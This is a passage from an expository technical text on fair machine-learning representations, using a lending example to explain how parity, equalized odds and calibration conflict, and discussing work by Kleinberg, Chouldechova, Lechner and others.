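An ordinary sufficient code already meets the calibration condition if sex affects repayment only through the record. The proof of the lower bound on leakage showed that I(Y;S|Z) = 0 for such codes, which is this condition. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make the same assumption about the record in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and point out that it loses no generality because the record may itself identify a person's group.

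Expanding I(Y,Z;S) in two orders links the three conditions:

I(Z;S) + I(Y;S|Z) = I(Y;S) + I(Z;S|Y).

If the leakage I(Z;S) is zero, then I(Y;S|Z) is at least I(Y;S). Removing all information about sex therefore breaks calibration whenever men and women have different base rates. The table gives the three terms, in bits, for codes from the running example, where 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women repay.

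| Code | I(Z;S), parity | I(Z;S\|Y), equalized odds | I(Y;S\|Z), calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = Y | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank code | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Z = E | 0 | 0.811 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |

The code Z = Y, which copies repayment, fails parity but meets every other condition. The rank code meets only parity, because the men it labels "unclear" repay and the women it labels "unclear" default. If a firm approves the "repaid" and "unclear" borrowers, two-thirds of the women it approves default and none of the men do.

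Kleinberg and colleagues warn that poor calibration gives decision-makers a reason to treat the groups differently. A firm that has the rank code and knows applicants' sex can avoid every default, but doing so brings back the 50-point gap in approval rates.

Calibration alone, however, is weak protection. If the record contained only sex and random bits, a copy of sex would be a sufficient code. It would give every man a score of 0.75 and every woman 0.25. These scores are calibrated, since no man and woman share a score, but a firm could use them to approve all the men and refuse all the women.

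### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can rarely satisfy both calibration and even a mild form of equalized odds. This form requires people who would repay to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who would default. A score can satisfy this and calibration only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

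The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, u the average score of those who would repay and v the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so pu + (1−p)v = p, and hence

v = [p/(1−p)] (1 − u).

In the running example, p/(1−p) is 3 for men and 1/3 for women. If both groups have the same u and v, then 3(1−u) must equal (1−u)/3. This is possible only when u = 1 and v = 0, which means perfect prediction. The code Z = Y meets this condition, but no lender's records predict repayment perfectly. If the base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the same value satisfies all the conditions but is useless for choosing among applicants.

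Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly satisfying all of the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. In lending terms, let q be the share of approved applicants who would repay. Then

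false positive rate = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−q)/q] × true positive rate.

Suppose a lender's base rates are 50 percent for men and 20 percent for women, as in the table that introduced the three criteria. If q is 75 percent and the true positive rate is 90 percent in both groups, the false positive rate must be 30 percent for men and 7.5 percent for women. A different lending rule could equalize the false positive rates, but then q or the true positive rate would have to differ between the groups.

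The formula helps explain a dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that Black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a score with equal reoffending rates among high-risk defendants had to have unequal error rates.

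Differences in false positive rates between groups matter when a high score leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose a court gives 2 months to low-risk defendants and 12 months to high-risk ones, and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points. Among people who would not reoffend, those in the group with the higher rate then serve 2 months more on average.

### Equalized odds as leakage falls

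With Z = Y, every rule a firm can build from Z satisfies equalized odds exactly. For example, approving everyone with Z = 1 gives a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes. With the rank code, if the firm approves everyone marked "repaid" and refuses everyone marked "defaulted", the results depend on how it treats borrowers marked "unclear".

| Treatment of "unclear" borrowers | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women | Equalized odds gap |
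|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67% | 67 points |
| Refuse all | 33% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 67 points |
| Approve a random half | 67% / 100% | 0 / 33% | 33 points |

All three rules satisfy parity, but the equalized odds gap with this code is zero only if a rule treats all three values alike, which makes the code useless.

Rearranging the earlier identity shows why removing information about sex can make equalized odds worse:

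I(Z;S|Y) = I(Z;S) + [I(Y;S|Z) − I(Y;S)].

Lowering the leakage reduces the first term on the right, but the bracket may grow by more. For example, a code could give repayment for a random half of borrowers and the rank code's value for the rest, with a flag showing which of the two it gives. Its leakage would be 0.094 bits, down from 0.189 for Z = Y, but I(Z;S|Y) would be 0.156 bits, up from zero. The bracket is positive when the code and repayment together reveal more about sex than the sum of what each reveals alone. If it is zero or negative, I(Z;S|Y) cannot exceed the leakage, so zero leakage also guarantees equalized odds. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest that this is why stronger compression narrowed the equalized odds gap on COMPAS but had no clear effect on Adult.

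In the Adult experiment, the difference between the groups' overall error rates (the error gap) rose as the parity gap fell. Between the two settings compared earlier, the parity gap fell from 8 points to zero, while the error gap rose from 12 to 19 points with a logistic regression and from 13 to 15 with a random forest. The plots over the full range of β show the same pattern.

The likely explanation is that, at the stronger setting, the classifier predicts a low income for almost everyone, which is wrong more often for men than for women. If a bank reported only the parity gap, this classifier would look completely successful.

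Training can target equalized odds directly by penalising I(Z;S|Y), as the Rényi method does. In *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (December 2025), Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund treat equalized odds as an exact constraint. They maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(Z;S|Y) = 0 and a limit on I(Z;X). They also limit how far each value of the code may shift the group probabilities, which allows the same kind of matrix calculation as in their earlier work on parity.

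The design assumes that the record and the sensitive attribute are related only through the label. This means that I(X;S|Y) = 0, and the data processing inequality then gives I(Z;S|Y) = 0 for every code computed from the record. Every such code therefore satisfies equalized odds, and the optimisation only has to manage the other two limits. For a lender, the assumption would mean that men and women who repay have the same distribution of occupations, working hours and marital status, but real records contain proxies that violate it.

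Like the earlier method, this one requires equal numbers of possible records, groups and labels. In the numerical example, the code again keeps only about 5 percent of the record's label information when the limit ε on each value is 0.01. Zamani and colleagues found that the best code without this limit keeps more. The method can solve a small, fully known problem with little computation, but it does not yet give a bank a way to achieve equalized odds.

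### Individuals and subgroups

All these criteria compare averages over groups, and Chouldechova and Roth stress that these averages guarantee little for any particular person. One definition of individual fairness requires that less qualified people never have an advantage over more qualified ones. The rank code can violate this requirement while satisfying parity. For example, a firm that approves a random half of the "unclear" borrowers approves a third of the women who would default and refuses a third of the men who would repay.

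Another definition requires that similar people receive similar treatment. It needs a measure of similarity for each task, which Chouldechova and Roth consider the main obstacle because agreeing on the measure means settling much of what is fair. Some later work relies on judges to estimate how similar two people are or to point out unfair decisions, but it still assumes that a correct measure exists.

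A VIB provides a guarantee of this general kind. For any rule applied to random codes, two borrowers' chances of approval differ by at most the total variation distance between their encoder distributions. If the encoder gives them means 0.1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference is at most 8 percentage points. But the encoder learns its measure of similarity from the recorded labels, so any bias in those labels can affect which borrowers it treats as alike. The guarantee also covers only the chances of approval, not the actual decisions, because the codes are random.

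Group averages can also hide discrimination against people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Suppose that younger men, younger women, older men and older women are equally common, and that the code is 1 for younger men and older women and 0 for everyone else. The code contains no information about sex or age separately, but it contains 1 bit about the combination. A firm that approves exactly the people with a 1 accepts half of each sex and half of each age group, but no younger women and no older men.

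The bank can prevent this by treating the combination as the sensitive attribute, as several of the experiments did. This becomes difficult with many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. If these are equally common, the Pinsker bound guarantees a gap of at most 5 points between any two of them only when the leakage is below about 0.0000035 bits.

Chouldechova and Roth describe methods that require statistical fairness for a very large class of subgroups, defined by simple rules, but someone still has to choose the class. They ask, for example, whether the class should include styles of clothing, which may be harmless to use on their own but not in combination with race or gender. A code cannot satisfy parity for every group the bank could define from its records, because a code independent of every such group would be independent of the record itself and therefore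 useless.

### New labels and new applicants

Zero leakage guarantees parity for any label a firm predicts, as long as the applicant population stays the same. If the population changes, the guarantee can fail. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any rule that approves some people and refuses others, there is a population in which the parity gap exceeds 90 percentage points. For example, one group could consist entirely of one kind of person whom the rule approves, and the other entirely of another kind whom it refuses.

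With the rank code, a less extreme change can cause the same problem. Suppose the bank uses its existing encoder at a new branch where 75 percent of both men and women repay. The encoder still marks every woman who would repay as "repaid", but only a third of the men who would. A firm that approves only borrowers marked "repaid" then accepts 75 percent of the women and 25 percent of the men, although the two groups repay equally often. With Z = Y, it would accept 75 percent of each group.

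Lechner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a local branch with 80 and 37 applicants. The change in group proportions alone would not break parity, because parity compares the groups' approval rates, not their sizes. Parity is at risk if the kinds of people who apply within each group also change.

Lechner and colleagues call the search for generally fair representations "basically a futile effort". *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) replies that their result rules out parity for all possible tasks at once, but not for a given task. The reply is correct, and Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable when the designer knows the population. A bank therefore has to test the representations again for each new group of applicants.

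Equalized odds is harder to carry over to new tasks because it depends on the label. Lechner and colleagues consider two different labels for the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no code can allow perfect prediction of both labels and also force every rule to satisfy equalized odds for both, because a firm can always use one label to make decisions about the other.

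For example, suppose half the borrowers would open a savings account if offered one, regardless of their sex or whether they would repay a loan. Suppose also that the code shows both who would open an account and who would repay. A firm could offer accounts only to people who would repay their loans. Among those who would open an account, 75 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women would then receive an offer. The true positive rates would differ by 50 percentage points, even though the base rate for opening an account is the same for men and women.

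How serious this is depends on who uses the codes. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users, users who care only about accuracy, and users who want to be fair. A firm that wanted accurate predictions about savings accounts would use the savings digit and satisfy equalized odds. The theorem therefore does not rule out codes that work well with users who aren't malicious, although real predictions are imperfect and their error rates can still differ between groups.

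Fair codes can also become unfair in combination. Suppose the bank gives lenders a random coin flip for each borrower, and gives insurers a digit that equals the coin flip for men and its opposite for women. Neither digit alone reveals anything about sex, but the two together reveal it exactly. Lechner and colleagues prove this with an example of eight people, in which two features are each perfectly fair but their combination is as unfair as possible. They also show that deleting a feature can make accurate decisions more or less fair, depending on which other features remain. A bank that releases several codes therefore needs to test them together.

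### When parity is the right aim

Chouldechova considers parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions from each group. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which parity matched people's sense of fairness better than other measures did, though they accept that other measures may suit some problems better. Parity is also useful when the labels are unreliable, because decisions that reproduce biased labels can still satisfy equalized odds and calibration.

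Parity makes less sense when a decision should follow a real difference between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where some conditions are much more common in one group than in another. Giving both groups the same rate of positive diagnoses would mean missing illness in one or treating healthy people in the other. Chouldechova likewise finds parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Lechner and colleagues argue that a court is not unfair if it convicts all the guilty and nobody else, even if conviction rates differ between groups.

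Lending falls between these cases. Approving women at the same rate as men may help undo past exclusion, but borrowers who cannot repay their loans may end up worse off. Chouldechova and Roth describe models in which lowering college admission standards could raise a group's qualifications over time, because more children would grow up with educated parents and more students would see a reason to prepare. They add that the models' predictions depend heavily on their assumptions.

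Correcting a past disadvantage usually requires knowing who suffered it. Chouldechova and Roth give an example in which the majority hire tutors for a college entrance exam, take it several times and report only their best score, while the minority do not. The same score then means different things for the two groups. If a model is trained to minimise average error without group membership as an input, it will mostly fit the majority and so make more mistakes about the minority. Including each applicant's group as an input allows the model to learn what a score means for that group.

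An encoder could make this correction before it removes the attribute, much as the rank code ranks men and women separately, but the bank must then decide how large the correction should be. Chouldechova and Roth point out that this requires explicit assumptions about how the data became biased, and that the loss of measured accuracy is immediate while the benefits are harder to see. If the assumptions prove wrong, a university or lender that has only the codes cannot revise the correction. It also cannot calculate its parity gap, equalized odds gap or calibration by group, because all three require each person's sensitive attribute.
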